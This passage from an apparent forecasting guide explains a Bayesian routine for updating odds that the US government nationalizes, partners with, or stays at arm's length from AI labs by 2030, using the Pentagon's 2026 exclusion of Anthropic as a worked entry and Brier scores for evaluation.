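Partnership comes first in every row, so that conclusion is fairly robust. The forecast of nationalization runs from 5% to 28%, and it depends more on the prior than on any plausible reading of the dispute. Zlotnick found the same with Cuba, where the evidence covered few separate subjects and so the starting odds strongly influenced the final ones. He suggested that an analyst in that position might do best to report how far the evidence had moved the odds. Here the analyst would report that it had hardly moved them, which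 forecasters with very different priors could accept.

Sensitivity tests can't detect every error. They only vary the numbers in the table, so they don't reveal a missing row or end state. Someone who has misunderstood the Pentagon's motives may also choose a range in which every value is wrong.

### A routine for updating

The steps below combine the practices that worked for the CIA's analysts with the definitions and priors already given. Repeating them once a month is often enough in quiet periods.

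1. Write down an intuitive forecast for the three end states before doing any arithmetic.
2. List the month's events, with one entry for each decision, however many reports or agencies it involved.
3. Note how sure you are that each event happened as described.
4. Estimate the chance of each event under every end state, given everything already on the list. Never enter zero.
5. Add one entry for what did not happen.
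6. Multiply, rescale and compare the result with the intuitive forecast. If they differ by more than about ten points, look for the entry responsible.
7. Repeat the calculation with a high and a low value for the most doubtful entries, and with at least two priors.

In a group, members should make their estimates separately, as Schweitzer's analysts did, and see one another's only afterwards.

Zlotnick points out that a government's public assurances, such as the Soviet claim in 1962 that aid to Cuba was defensive, become weaker evidence of its policy as time passes. Schweitzer's forecasts always covered the next 30 days, so the group dropped old evidence and recalculated from the original estimates, which it also revised from time to time. A forecast for January 1, 2030 has a fixed date, so a statute passed in 2026 should stay on the list, while a remark by an official who has since left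 can come off. Removing an outdated entry and recalculating is safer than adding a new signal to cancel it.

The written record makes all this possible. An entry for the exclusion of Anthropic might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Pentagon excludes Anthropic after it refuses a contract clause, February 27, 2026 |
| Merged with it | Trump's order, the March 3 determination, agencies' cancellations |
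| Chances under the three end states | 40%, 60%, 70% |
| Forecast before | 16%, 64%, 20% |
| Forecast after | 11%, 65%, 24% |
| Main reason | A government that wanted the lab would more probably have compelled it |
| What would change the estimate | Evidence that officials meant to weaken the company and then acquire it |

With three outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the three squared gaps between forecast and result. A final forecast of 11% for nationalization, 70% for partnership and 19% for an arm's-length relation would score 0.14 if partnership followed, 1.16 for an arm's-length relation and 1.32 for nationalization. Nobody will know the result until 2030, but forecasters can score the signposts sooner. The earlier table gives each event an overall chance, such as 39% for a minority stake by the end of 2027. If events with forecasts near 40% happen only 10% of the time, some of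 the chances in the table are too high. Scoring the intuitive forecasts as well will show whether the arithmetic makes the forecasts more accurate.

These scores also depend on how the question is worded. Days after the Pentagon's announcement, a prediction market gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lin later struck down the designation under one law, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion under another. The forecast scores 0.08 if the question was about the first law and 0.52 if it was about the second.
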